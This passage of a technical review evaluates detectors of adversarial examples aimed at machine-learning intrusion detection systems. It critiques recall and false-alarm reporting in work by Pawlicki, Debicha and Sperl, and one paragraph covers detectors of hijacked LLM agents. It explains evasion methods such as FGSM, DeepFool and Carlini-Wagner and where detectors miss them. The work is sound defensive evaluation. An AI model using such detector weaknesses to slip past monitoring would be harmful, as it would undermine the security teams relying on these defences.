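Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the same argument applies to intrusion detection in general. The fallacy is to judge a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson's introductory example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

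Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. With two intrusions a day and ten records per intrusion, one record in 50,000 would belong to an intrusion. Even with perfect recall, the system would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct. Lowering recall to 0.7 would have a smaller effect, reducing the share of correct alarms from two-thirds to 58% at the 1 in 100,000 rate.

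Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. Axelsson therefore recommends judging the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. The site's million records make up 100,000 events of ten records each. A detector with the forest's error rates would raise about 9,000 false alarms a day there, for two real intrusions.

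Axelsson chose the frequencies as plausible assumptions and calls them subjective, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. It applies more strongly to a detector of adversarial examples, because altered attacks are a subset of all attacks and so can't be more common.

Two decades later, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) still listed the mistake among ten common pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. In their example, a detector catches 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%, but with 100 benign cases for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy in 10% of them. The updated version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), reports that a related pitfall, using performance measures that don't suit the application,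 was fully present in 33%. In a commentary on that version, *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, Biggio notes that when malicious events are very rare, even extremely low false alarm rates are unacceptable in many security applications.

Pawlicki's thesis avoids the fallacy by reporting precision alongside recall, but the two reviews that summarise the experiment report only the recall.

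### What a pooled recall can hide

The 0.99 is a pooled recall, a single figure for four attack methods with 1,397 samples each. If a detector makes M misses in total, the worst case for a single method is that all M fall on it. With k methods of equal size and a pooled recall R, the recall on any one method is therefore at least

1 − k·(1 − R),

or zero if that is negative. Pawlicki's five detectors come out like this:

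| Detector | Pooled recall | Approximate misses | Lowest possible recall on one method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | 56 | 96% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.99 | 56 | 96% |
| Neural network | 0.91 | 503 | 64% |
| AdaBoost | 0.90 | 559 | 60% |
| SVM | 0.79 | 1,173 | 16% |

With four equal groups, a recall of 0.99 thus means that the forest missed few of any method's samples. The SVM's recall of 0.79 is much less informative, because the SVM might have caught 79% of each method's samples, or all the samples of three methods and only 16% of the fourth.

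The guarantee gets weaker as the groups get smaller. With eight methods, a pooled recall of 0.99 allows a recall of 0.92 on one of them, and with a hundred it allows complete failure on one. The same applies to the kinds of traffic that the attacker altered. Based on the proportions in CICIDS2017, about five of the 1,397 flows came from botnets, so the four alterations produced about 20 botnet samples. The forest missed about 56 samples in total, so it could have missed every altered botnet flow and still had a recall of 0.99.

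Pooling also gives some methods more weight than others. BIM and PGD may have produced identical samples, since their evasion counts match. If they did, one attack makes up half the pool. A detector that catches all of the BIM and PGD samples but only 60% of the others would have a pooled recall of 0.80, compared with 0.73 if BIM and PGD counted as one method.

In Alatawi's results, the best system labelled an average of only 3% of altered attacks as normal traffic after it was trained on adversarial examples. The rate was zero for seven of the eight attack methods and 27% for the eighth, ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying a model many times. An attacker who can choose the method would choose ZOO, so 27% is a better guide to the risk than the 3% average.

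### Adversarial samples that never fooled the IDS

A detector adds protection mainly when it flags a sample that evades the IDS. If the IDS has already raised an alarm, the operator can at most learn from the detector that somebody has tampered with the flow. In part B of the data, 3,975 of the 5,588 adversarial samples evaded the IDS. Of the rest, 1,338 were Carlini-Wagner samples. Flagging those counts towards the detector's recall but stops almost nothing that the IDS would have missed.

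Pawlicki doesn't report recall for evading samples alone, but we can bound it from the published numbers if we assume the test data from part D behaved like part B. In the worst case, every miss was an evading sample, and the forest's recall on evading samples would still be 98.6%. The IDS alone would have let 71% of the altered attacks through. With the forest added, at most about 1% would have got past both models. The SVM's recall on evading samples could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

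Only 59 Carlini-Wagner samples evaded the IDS, and the forest's recall, pooled across attacks, allows for about 56 misses. The forest may therefore have caught all 59 or as few as three, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how well it detects Carlini-Wagner samples that evade the IDS. A version of the attack with a larger safety margin would have produced many more evading samples and made a real test possible.

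*Feature Squeezing* (2017) avoids this problem by counting successful and failed adversarial examples separately and reporting detection rates for the successful ones by attack method. Its detector compares a network's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy of that image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the best single way of simplifying the images caught 55% of the successful BIM examples but only 18.75% of the successful FGSM ones. A pooled figure that included failed attacks could easily have hidden this difference.

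### False alarms on ordinary attacks

The false alarms also differ in how much harm they do, because the non-adversarial class contained both benign flows and unaltered attacks. If part D had the same mix as part B, about 405,380 of the 543,661 non-adversarial flows were benign and 138,280 were unaltered attacks. When the detector flags a benign flow, someone may spend time investigating harmless traffic or cut off a legitimate user. False alarms on unaltered attacks do little harm, because the IDS already flags about 97% of those attacks.

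The thesis doesn't give the split of false alarms between benign flows and ordinary attacks. If all 48,060 were on benign flows, the detector flagged 11.9% of benign traffic; if all were on ordinary attacks, it flagged 35% of those. There is some reason to expect many were on ordinary attacks. A quarter of the adversarial training data consisted of Carlini-Wagner samples, which are slightly altered attacks, and a forest that learned to flag them would probably flag similar unaltered attacks too.

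The difference matters for the precision estimates above, which assume that the false alarm rate stays at 9% as prevalence falls. That holds only if the mix of non-adversarial flows stays the same. On a real network nearly all of these flows would be benign, so the overall rate would move towards the rate on benign flows, which could be anything from 0 to 12%. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a rate of 12% would put precision slightly below the 0.001 in the table, while a rate near zero would make it much higher.

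Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured a similar effect in detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of a software agent built on a language model. One detector ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. But when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was only 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. With attacks still at 2%, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending on the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

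An operator could also avoid many of the less serious false alarms by running the detector only on flows that the IDS labels benign. All evading samples have that label, so the detector would still check every one. The operator would then need to know the recall on evading samples and the false alarm rate on flows labeled benign, but Pawlicki reports neither.

### What a useful test report would state

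A report on a detector of this type should give recall separately for each attack method and each attack strength (ε), since a detector can do well at one strength and poorly at another. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a comparison of detectors for images, reports its results this way. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, doubling the strength of FGSM raised the recall of one detector, LID, from 72% to 90% but lowered that of another, NIC, from 67% to 60%, so stronger attacks are not always easier to detect.

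For each method and strength, the report should also give the number of evading samples and the recall on those alone. It makes sense to start from flows that the IDS catches before any alteration, because otherwise some of the attacks counted as successful will be flows that the IDS would have missed anyway, like 44 of the 1,397 that Pawlicki drew.

Recall also needs to be reported with a false alarm rate, preferably a low one that the researchers fix in advance. An operator can usually trade recall for fewer false alarms by requiring more than a simple majority of a random forest's trees to flag a flow. Pawlicki trained the forest on balanced data, so a 50% vote means roughly an even chance that a flow is adversarial only where half of all flows are. If vote shares are a fair estimate of probability, an even chance at a prevalence of 1% would take about 99% of the votes, because the prior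 odds are 99 times lower. The thesis reports results at one setting per detector, so the forest's recall at a false alarm rate of 1% or 0.1% remains unknown.

A stricter limit on false alarms doesn't necessarily lower recall much. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tests two limits on the false-alarm rate of a detector of ordinary flooding attacks. At 340 flows per second and a prevalence of 1%, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% cut the expected false alarms from about 7,400 an hour to 313, while the share of missed attacks rose only from 0.08% to 0.11%. At the same traffic and prevalence, the forest's 9% false-alarm rate would mean about 109,000 false alarms an hour. The forest might lose more recall under a strict limit than the flood detector did, because altered flows may be harder to separate from normal traffic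 than floods are.

Researchers should choose the threshold without looking at the test data. Arp and colleagues list tuning on the test set as a pitfall, because an operator can't tune on future traffic. Measuring a very low false alarm rate also requires many benign test flows. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give the example of a detector that raised 12 false alarms on 6,000 benign cases. The measured rate is 0.2%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is 0.324%, assuming the cases are independent. Under the same assumption, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 benign flows with no false alarms.

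Pawlicki's test set has roughly 400,000 benign flows, which is nominally enough for that. But neighbouring flows often resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent flows. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* estimates that the 469,029 overlapping groups of flow records in one of its tests carried only as much information as about 25,000 independent ones. Allowing for this widened the 95% interval for the false alarm rate from 0.83–1.18% to 0.42–1.74%.

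## Tests on attacks the detector was not trained on

Pawlicki tested the five detectors on the same four attack methods used to generate their training data. An attacker can use a different method, so a harder test leaves at least one method out of training. One way to prepare a detector for unseen methods is to train it on some attacks and hope that others disturb the neural network similarly. Another is to train it only on normal traffic and have it flag whatever differs.

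Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022), in *TAD*, built two IDSs, attacked each with four methods, trained separate detectors on each method and tested every detector on all four. The same experiment appears as a chapter of Debicha's thesis.

### DeepFool and the test sets

Three of the methods were FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The fourth, DeepFool, looks for the shortest route to the boundary where the label changes. Let g be the alarm score, meaning the attack logit minus the benign logit. DeepFool treats the network as linear in the neighbourhood of the flow and takes the step

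r = −g(x) · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖².

If the score were linear, one step would land exactly on the boundary. In a real network it usually doesn't, so DeepFool recomputes the gradient and steps again. It also multiplies the change by a number slightly above 1 so that the flow crosses the boundary.

In the two-neuron IDS, the flow (0.35, 0.30) has a score of 0.25, and the gradient is (5, −5). The step is therefore (−0.025, 0.025), which moves the flow to (0.325, 0.325), the same point that Carlini-Wagner reaches without a safety margin. With a multiplier of 1.02, the flow ends at (0.3245, 0.3255), where the score is −0.005.

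Debicha and colleagues drew more than 50,000 records from each of NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017, half attacks and half normal. They changed the features directly but kept some fixed, such as the protocol and the service, and capped the changes at 10%. They acknowledge that the altered flows may still not be realistic. Their attacker knows everything about the IDS but nothing about the detector, so the experiment doesn't cover adaptive attackers.

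Each of the four attack methods has its own set, which combines the original records, labelled clean, with an altered copy of every record, labelled adversarial, so half of each set is adversarial. Half of the adversarial samples started as normal records rather than attack records. A fifth set mixes the four methods in equal shares.

### Frozen layers or a retrained copy

The first IDS, which Debicha and colleagues call serial, is a feed-forward network with three hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. They attached one detector to the output of each hidden layer. Each detector adds one or two layers of its own and ends in a single output, the estimated probability that the flow is adversarial.

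They compared three ways of training such a detector. The simplest is to freeze the IDS's layers and train only the new ones. This is close to Pawlicki's method, except that Pawlicki's detectors received the outputs of all layers at once. The second, fine-tuning, also retrains the layers that the detector shares with the IDS, which changes the IDS itself. The third is to copy the shared layers and retrain the copy.

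The comparison used FGSM on NSL-KDD and averaged three runs. The ranges cover four sizes of detector, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Treatment of the IDS's layers | Average detection rate | Change in the IDS's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 83.6–86.1% | none |
| Shared and retrained | 96.1–96.9% | −0.6% to −4.8% |
| Copied and retrained | 96.8–97.3% | none |

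Retraining the layers instead of freezing them added more than ten points, while the size of the detector hardly mattered. Debicha and colleagues attribute the gain to the similarity of the two tasks, since what the IDS has learned about intrusions helps the detector recognise altered flows. But similarity alone would help the frozen layers just as much. A fuller explanation is that an IDS discards information it doesn't need for its own task.

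In the two-neuron IDS, the flow (0.10, 0.30) gives the first neuron a negative sum, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second neuron gives 0.80. The flow (0.13, 0.31) also produces (0, 0.80). No amount of training lets a detector tell the two flows apart if it receives only these activations, but a detector that can adjust the IDS's weights can recover the difference.

FGSM probably makes the frozen layers look worse than other attacks would. Its equal-sized shifts form a regular pattern that is easy to see in the features themselves but may fade in layers trained for another purpose.

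Debicha and colleagues chose the retrained copy for all further tests. Retraining weakens the detector's link to the IDS's hidden-layer activations, because the copy's neurons no longer respond as the IDS's neurons do. The detector is now a separate classifier of the flow's features that started from the IDS's weights. The comparison doesn't include a network of the same size trained from random weights, so it can't show whether the detector needs the IDS at all.

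### A detection rate that starts at 50%

Here are the scores of the first detector on the serial IDS, in percent. Each row is one training set and each column one test set:

| Dataset | Trained on | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | FGSM | 99.6 | 84.1 | 70.6 | 51.0 |
| NSL-KDD | PGD | 71.8 | 83.8 | 70.0 | 50.9 |
| NSL-KDD | DeepFool | 71.9 | 80.6 | 70.4 | 51.1 |
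| NSL-KDD | Carlini-Wagner | 53.6 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 58.8 |
| NSL-KDD | All four | 94.4 | 82.1 | 69.5 | 58.1 |
| CICIDS2017 | FGSM | 99.8 | 78.9 | 71.5 | 54.6 |
| CICIDS2017 | PGD | 93.8 | 86.5 | 74.8 | 55.2 |
| CICIDS2017 | DeepFool | 91.2 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 54.7 |
| CICIDS2017 | Carlini-Wagner | 62.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| CICIDS2017 | All four | 99.0 | 85.1 | 77.8 | 71.9 |

Debicha and colleagues call these figures detection rates and define them as recall, but they can't be recall and appear to be accuracy. They write that a detector that classifies almost every sample as legitimate achieves "only a 50% detection rate". The recall of such a detector is close to zero, but its accuracy is about 50% if half the samples are adversarial, because it gets the clean half right. The lowest of the several hundred scores in the tables is 49.33%, which also fits accuracy better, since recall could fall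 to 0.

With recall r and false alarm rate f, accuracy on a balanced set is

A = (r + 1 − f) / 2,

and therefore

r = 2A − 1 + f.

The paper doesn't report the false alarm rate f, but f can't exceed 2(1 − A), even with perfect recall, where A is the detector's score in the tables. The clean half of each test set is the same original data, so a detector should have the same f in all four columns, and the highest score in its row gives the tightest limit. For the detector trained on FGSM examples from NSL-KDD, that score is 99.57%, so f is at most 0.9%.

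The other scores in the row then correspond to recalls of 68–69% for PGD, 41–42% for DeepFool and 2–3% for Carlini-Wagner. On CICIDS2017 the same calculation gives about 58%, 43% and 9%. A "detection rate" of 71% on an unseen attack therefore means the detector missed more than half of the altered flows. The method doesn't work for rows where every score is low, such as Carlini-Wagner on NSL-KDD, because the limit on f is too loose.

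The calculated false alarm rate is below 1%, far lower than the 9% of Pawlicki's forest, though the two experiments used different samples and attack settings.

### Why Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool were harder to detect

Debicha and colleagues point out that FGSM and PGD are closely related, so training a detector on one partly prepares it for the other. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool construct their changes differently. These similarities and differences explain only part of the pattern, because on NSL-KDD even the detector trained on Carlini-Wagner scored just 58.8% on that attack.

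The size of the changes probably matters too, since both methods keep them as small as they can. In the two-neuron IDS, FGSM moves the activations by a distance of 0.36, and DeepFool moves them half as far, to about (0.65, 0.65). The flow altered by DeepFool therefore stays closer to ordinary attacks, which gives a detector less evidence to use.

Image networks show a related effect. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, compared altered and normal images layer by layer. FGSM images already stood out in the early layers. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD images looked normal for several layers and differed most in the last ones. Debicha and colleagues found almost no difference between their three detectors, but they had retrained the layers, so their result provides little evidence about where the IDS's own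 activations reveal an attack.

Some Carlini-Wagner samples may also have been hard to detect because the attack failed and left them almost unchanged, as seems to have happened in Pawlicki's experiment. *TAD* doesn't report how many samples evaded the intrusion detection system for any method, so the recall on those samples alone is unknown.

### An IDS with parallel branches

The second IDS follows Kitsune, an earlier system that groups correlated features and gives each group its own small network. Debicha and colleagues used up to nine groups for NSL-KDD and up to five for CICIDS2017. When Kitsune's clustering left a feature alone in a group, they moved it into one of the smaller remaining groups. Each group's network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons and labels the flow using only that group's features. A final network combines these labels into one.

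On NSL-KDD, Carlini-Wagner reduced this parallel IDS's F1 score from 81% to 15%, and on CICIDS2017, PGD reduced it from 98% to 10%. The experimenters generated the adversarial changes for each small network separately. An attacker would more naturally target the IDS as a whole, and the resulting changes could differ.

Each small network has its own detector, again built from a retrained copy of its layers. The fourteen detectors' average scores across all training and test sets ranged from 50.23% to 86.96%. One detector scored exactly 50.00% in 24 of its 25 tests, no better than chance. Debicha and colleagues believe that attacks often change certain features but not others, so a detector whose group contains few altered features has little to detect.

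### Combining the detectors

Debicha and colleagues tried three fusion rules for combining the outputs of detectors that disagree. Two were majority voting, which gives each detector one vote, and simple Bayes averaging, which averages the detectors' scores for each label and picks the label with the higher mean.

The Dempster-Shafer rule treats each detector as a source of evidence. A detector distributes a total mass of 1 over three possible answers: adversarial, clean, or "either", which expresses that it doesn't know. To combine two detectors, the rule multiplies every mass from the first by every mass from the second and credits each product to whatever the two answers have in common. Products of contradictory answers drop out, and the rest are rescaled to add up to 1:

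M(A) ∝ Σ M₁(B) · M₂(C), summed over all B and C with B ∩ C = A.

The paper doesn't explain how it converts a detector's output into masses. In the simplest version, detector i puts a mass of pᵢ on adversarial, 1 − pᵢ on clean and nothing on "either". The combined mass on adversarial is then

p = p₁p₂…pₙ / ( p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ).

Suppose one of five detectors picks up clear changes in the features and outputs 0.99 for adversarial, while the other four pick up little and output 0.3 each. Majority voting labels the flow clean by four votes to one, and so does simple averaging, with a mean of 0.44. Dempster-Shafer gives 0.99 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0080 for adversarial and 0.01 × 0.7⁴ = 0.0024 for clean. After rescaling, the adversarial score is 0.77, so the rule flags the flow. One detector with a near-certain score can therefore outweigh several with less certain scores. However, a single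 detector that assigns all its mass to clean prevents the flow from being flagged, whatever the others output.

These are the averages over all training and test sets:

| | NSL-KDD, serial | NSL-KDD, parallel | CICIDS2017, serial | CICIDS2017, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 69.99% | 73.71% | 76.28% | 86.96% |
| Majority vote | 69.92% | 65.14% | 76.67% | 80.07% |
| Simple averaging | 70.65% | 80.56% | 78.14% | 86.41% |
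| Dempster-Shafer | 70.71% | 81.85% | 78.30% | 88.67% |

On the serial IDS, fusion added at most two points. All three detectors start from the same complete set of features, and Debicha and colleagues conclude that they probably give the same answer for most samples, so combining them changes nothing for those samples. On the parallel IDS, each detector covers different features, so one can detect an adversarial example that another cannot. Majority voting wastes this advantage because the detectors that miss the example outvote the one that detects it.

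Fusion beat the best single detector by about eight points on NSL-KDD but by less than two on CICIDS2017. This comparison slightly understates fusion's practical benefit, since an operator can't know which detector will do best against the next attack.

### Seen and unseen attacks on the parallel IDS

With Dempster-Shafer fusion, the scores for the parallel IDS were as follows, again in percent:

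| Dataset | Trained on | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | FGSM | 99.9 | 95.4 | 86.8 | 51.0 |
| NSL-KDD | PGD | 93.5 | 99.1 | 79.2 | 51.1 |
| NSL-KDD | DeepFool | 80.8 | 72.3 | 100.0 | 52.7 |
| NSL-KDD | Carlini-Wagner | 61.4 | 54.3 | 80.0 | 93.1 |
| NSL-KDD | All four | 98.2 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 88.9 |
| CICIDS2017 | FGSM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 51.1 |
| CICIDS2017 | PGD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 51.3 |
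| CICIDS2017 | DeepFool | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 75.4 |
| CICIDS2017 | Carlini-Wagner | 99.4 | 95.9 | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| CICIDS2017 | All four | 99.9 | 99.8 | 91.7 | 88.4 |

The overall averages of 81.85% on NSL-KDD and 88.67% on CICIDS2017 include tests on the attack each detector was trained on as well as tests on other attacks. The averages were 98.0% and 98.6% when the training and test attacks were the same, and 71.5% and 83.4% when they differed.

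The detectors again did worst on Carlini-Wagner. On CICIDS2017, those trained on FGSM or PGD caught almost every FGSM and PGD sample, 39–40% of DeepFool samples, and only 2–3% of Carlini-Wagner samples. These recall figures can be derived from the detectors' scores because they raised almost no false alarms.

Detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner did transfer on this dataset, scoring at least 89% on every other attack. This suggests that learning to detect subtle changes also prepares a detector for coarser ones. But on NSL-KDD, detectors trained the same way scored 61.4% on FGSM and 54.3% on PGD. These opposite results don't support a general rule about which attack to train on.

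Training on all four attack methods worked best overall. The scores correspond to a recall of roughly 77% for Carlini-Wagner on CICIDS2017, with a false alarm rate of at most 0.3%. On the mixed test set, recall was about 90%. At a prevalence of 1%, precision would therefore be close to 0.8, compared with 0.10 for Pawlicki's forest. However, these results don't show how well the detector handles unseen attacks, because it was trained on all four.

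Some of the scores for the parallel detectors may be unreliable. The mixed test set contains the four attack methods in equal shares, so the score on it should equal the average of the scores on the four single-method sets. For the first serial detector, the mixed score and the average agree to within 0.4 points in every row. For the parallel detectors trained on FGSM from NSL-KDD, the average is 83.3% but the reported mixed score is 75.3%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which may come from different training runs or different test samples.

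Debicha and colleagues also appear to have used the test data to choose the final version of each detector. They trained each detector for thirty epochs, evaluated it every ten, and kept the best version. Arp and colleagues list using test data this way as a pitfall, although choosing among three versions probably raised the scores only slightly.

A larger worry is that the results may be due to chance, since the tables give one number per combination, without a spread. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested ordinary intrusion detectors on attack families missing from their training data and repeated each test with five random seeds. One neural network caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and 0.0% with each of the other four. Those detectors classified flows rather than looking for adversarial changes, but a cross-attack score based on one run could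 be just as unstable.

### Comparison with a second, hardened IDS

Debicha and colleagues compared their fused detectors with a method that uses a second IDS instead of a dedicated detector. They trained this IDS on equal numbers of clean and adversarial samples, all correctly labeled, and ran it in parallel with the original. The method flags a flow as adversarial if the two IDSs disagree about it. Its balanced accuracy averaged 71.69% on NSL-KDD and 74.05% on CICIDS2017, compared with 81.85% and 88.67% for the fused detectors.

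On unseen attacks alone, the fused detectors' lead over the hardened IDS shrinks to about five points on NSL-KDD (71.5% against 66.6%) and stays at about 15 points on CICIDS2017. However, the hardened IDS did better on unseen Carlini-Wagner samples in CICIDS2017. Trained on FGSM, it scored 70.6% on them, while the fused detectors scored 51.1%.

The scoring also puts the rival method at a disadvantage. If an altered flow does not evade the original IDS, both networks label it correctly, and because their labels match, the method raises no alarm. The test still counts this as a miss. Limiting the comparison to samples that evade the IDS would have been fairer and might have produced a smaller gap.

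### Learning only what normal traffic looks like

A detector that never sees an adversarial example in training can't become too specialised in one attack method. The usual tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. With E for the compressing half and D for the rebuilding half, training makes the reconstruction error

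‖x − D(E(x))‖²

as small as possible on normal data. Because the few numbers in the middle can't hold everything, the autoencoder learns the regularities of normal data and rebuilds other data badly. A high error therefore serves as an alarm. The operator picks a threshold, for instance the error that only 1% of normal flows exceed, which fixes the false alarm rate at about 1% as long as traffic doesn't change.

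The input x can be a flow's features or the activations of an IDS. Using activations can help because successive layers may amplify a small change in the features. Wójcik and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the activations of several layers of an image network, using only normal images. The reconstruction error rose as they strengthened an attack, and it was a more useful signal than the size of the compressed representation.

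The invented activation pairs used earlier for the decision tree show how the approach can fail. The two benign flows and two ordinary attacks lie close to the line h₂ = 1.06 − 0.7h₁, so an autoencoder with a single unit in its middle layer could rebuild all four fairly well. The altered attack at (0.50, 0.75) is also close to the line, about 0.04 above it, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary attack at (0.80, 0.55). The autoencoder would therefore miss the altered flow, which the decision tree caught easily. For the autoencoder to detect them, adversarial activations have to break a regularity of normal traffic, and falling into a gap between two groups of normal flows may not be enough.

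D'Angelo, Ficco and Palmieri (2026), in *Inter-layer autoencoder for mitigating evasion attacks against network intrusion detection systems*, tested a defence of this general type that requires no prior knowledge of the specific attack and no retraining of the network it protects. They trained a target network on UNSW-NB15 and derived attacks from that dataset that were meant to preserve the function of the traffic. They report that, under these constraints and their assumptions about the attacker, the defence recognised every adversarial sample and outperformed the leading existing methods.

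The abstract gives no false alarm rate, however, and a detector that flagged every flow would also recognise every adversarial sample.

### Activation analysis on intrusion data

In *A³*, Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger (2020) used activations to detect ordinary intrusions rather than adversarial examples. Their method grew out of a detector for adversarial examples that Sperl had tested on other kinds of data. In *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis*, Sperl (2023) justifies the extension by reasoning that a trained network should behave distinctively whenever it processes input unlike its training data, whether or not someone has deliberately altered that input.

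The method uses three networks. The target network is an autoencoder trained on normal traffic, and for NSL-KDD it has seven hidden layers with 725 neurons in total. The alarm network takes the outputs of all the target network's hidden neurons and estimates the probability that the flow is anomalous. The third network supplies artificial anomalies. In the tests on network data, it was a random number generator that drew every feature from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.

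During training, the target's weights stay fixed and the alarm network minimises

L = H(y, ŷ(x)) + λ · H(1, ŷ(x̄)),

where H is the cross-entropy, y the true label of a flow x, x̄ an artificial anomaly and λ = 1. The first term teaches the alarm network to label real flows correctly, and the second teaches it to flag noise.

This approach relies only partly on normal traffic, because on network data Sperl and colleagues also gave the alarm network 100 labelled real attacks. They trained it without labelled anomalies only in experiments on images of handwritten digits, where the results were strong for one choice of normal digits and much weaker for another.

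To test unseen intrusions, they took the 100 attacks from some families and added others to the test set. The table shows average precision (precision averaged over the range of recall) and AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attack above a random normal flow. The last column is for the same target autoencoder with its reconstruction error as the alarm:

| Dataset | Families with known examples | Families added in the test | Activation analysis | Reconstruction error |
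|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Denial of service, probes | Unauthorised access, privilege escalation | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| NSL-KDD | Unauthorised access, privilege escalation | Denial of service, probes | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Brute force, web, denial of service, infiltration | Botnet | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Botnet, web, denial of service, infiltration | Brute force | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.90 |

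On NSL-KDD, the activations did not improve on the reconstruction error, even with 100 labelled attacks. An isolation forest, which looks for flows that a few random splits can separate from the rest, did slightly better than both, at 0.96 and 0.94. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a larger and newer dataset, the activations raised average precision by seven to nine points but hardly changed AUC. The isolation forest scored only 0.19 on this dataset.

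The test sets contain both known and unknown attack families, so these scores don't show how well the method did on the unknown ones alone. Average precision also depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. The method's average precision was 0.76 when the only attacks in the NSL-KDD test set were unauthorised access and privilege escalation. It rose to 0.94 when the test set also included the far more numerous denial-of-service attacks and probes, even though the detector had not been trained on either.

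The results also don't establish that the alarm network would detect an adversarial change. The artificial anomalies consist of random values, more than 60% of which fall outside the features' normal range of 0 to 1. An adversarial example is far subtler, a real flow with small, calculated changes. The alarm network might still catch an evading sample because the sample's activations look like those of an attack. That would be good enough for an operator, but Sperl and colleagues didn't test it on network traffic.

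*A³* uses the target network's hidden activations but not its reconstruction error. *End-to-End Convolutional Activation Anomaly Analysis for Anomaly Detection* (2024) calls this a drawback and combines the two signals. The NSL-KDD results suggest that the error alone can be as informative as the activations.

A detector can also have a high AUC but very low recall. On a corrected version of CICIDS2017, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports an AUC of 0.90 for an autoencoder that caught only 4.6% of flows from unseen attack families at a false alarm rate of 1%. The autoencoder ranked most attacks above most normal flows, but a 1% false alarm rate requires a threshold above 99% of normal flows, and few attacks had errors that high. An alarm from this autoencoder multiplies the odds of an attack by 4.6, compared with 11 for Pawlicki's forest. Sperl and colleagues report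 AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93 in their tests with unseen families, and describe a steep rise in recall at low false alarm rates on their validation data. They don't report recall on the test data at a fixed false alarm rate, which an operator would need.

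## Comparison with defences that do not read activations

On NSL-KDD, raising an alarm based on the error in reconstructing a flow's features worked just as well as Sperl and colleagues' activation-based detector. Detectors of adversarial examples may not need activations either. A detector that reads activations needs access to the inside of the IDS and retraining whenever the IDS changes, while one that uses only the features works with any IDS, even a random forest.

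### What activations can and cannot add

The IDS computes its activations from the features and nothing else. A result in information theory, the data processing inequality, states that no calculation on data can add information about where the data came from. Write A for whether a flow is adversarial, x for its features and h for its activations. Then

I(A; h) ≤ I(A; x),

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The best possible detector on features is therefore at least as good as the best possible detector on activations. It may be better, because ReLU erases some differences between flows.

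Real detectors fall short of the best possible one, since they learn from limited data with a particular algorithm. Activations can help them by presenting the same information in a more convenient form. In the two-neuron IDS, nothing is lost as long as both neurons are active, because simple algebra recovers the features:

x₁ = (3h₁ + 2h₂) / 10
x₂ = (h₁ + 4h₂) / 10.

But distances between flows are different in the activations. FGSM moved the flow by 0.07 in the features and by 0.36 in the activations, about five times as far. Raising both features by 0.05 also moves the flow by 0.07 in the features, but it moves the activations by only 0.14 and leaves the alarm score unchanged. A nearest-neighbour rule on activations therefore gives extra weight to the changes that affect the label. A decision tree can also benefit, because one threshold on h₁ is a threshold on 4x₁ − 2x₂, a slanted line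 that a tree on the features could only approximate with many splits, each on a single feature.

The stretching also amplifies the natural variation in ordinary attacks and benign flows, because they differ along the same direction as the attacker's changes. Whether altered flows stand out more therefore depends on the data.

One result from Debicha and colleagues favours working from the features. Their detectors did better on FGSM samples when they could retrain a copy of the IDS's layers, which in effect meant working from the features.

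Yuan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness*, used activations to measure local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a flow's neighbours spread out. With r₁ to r_k as the distances to the k nearest clean flows, the estimate is

LID = −1 / ( (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ).

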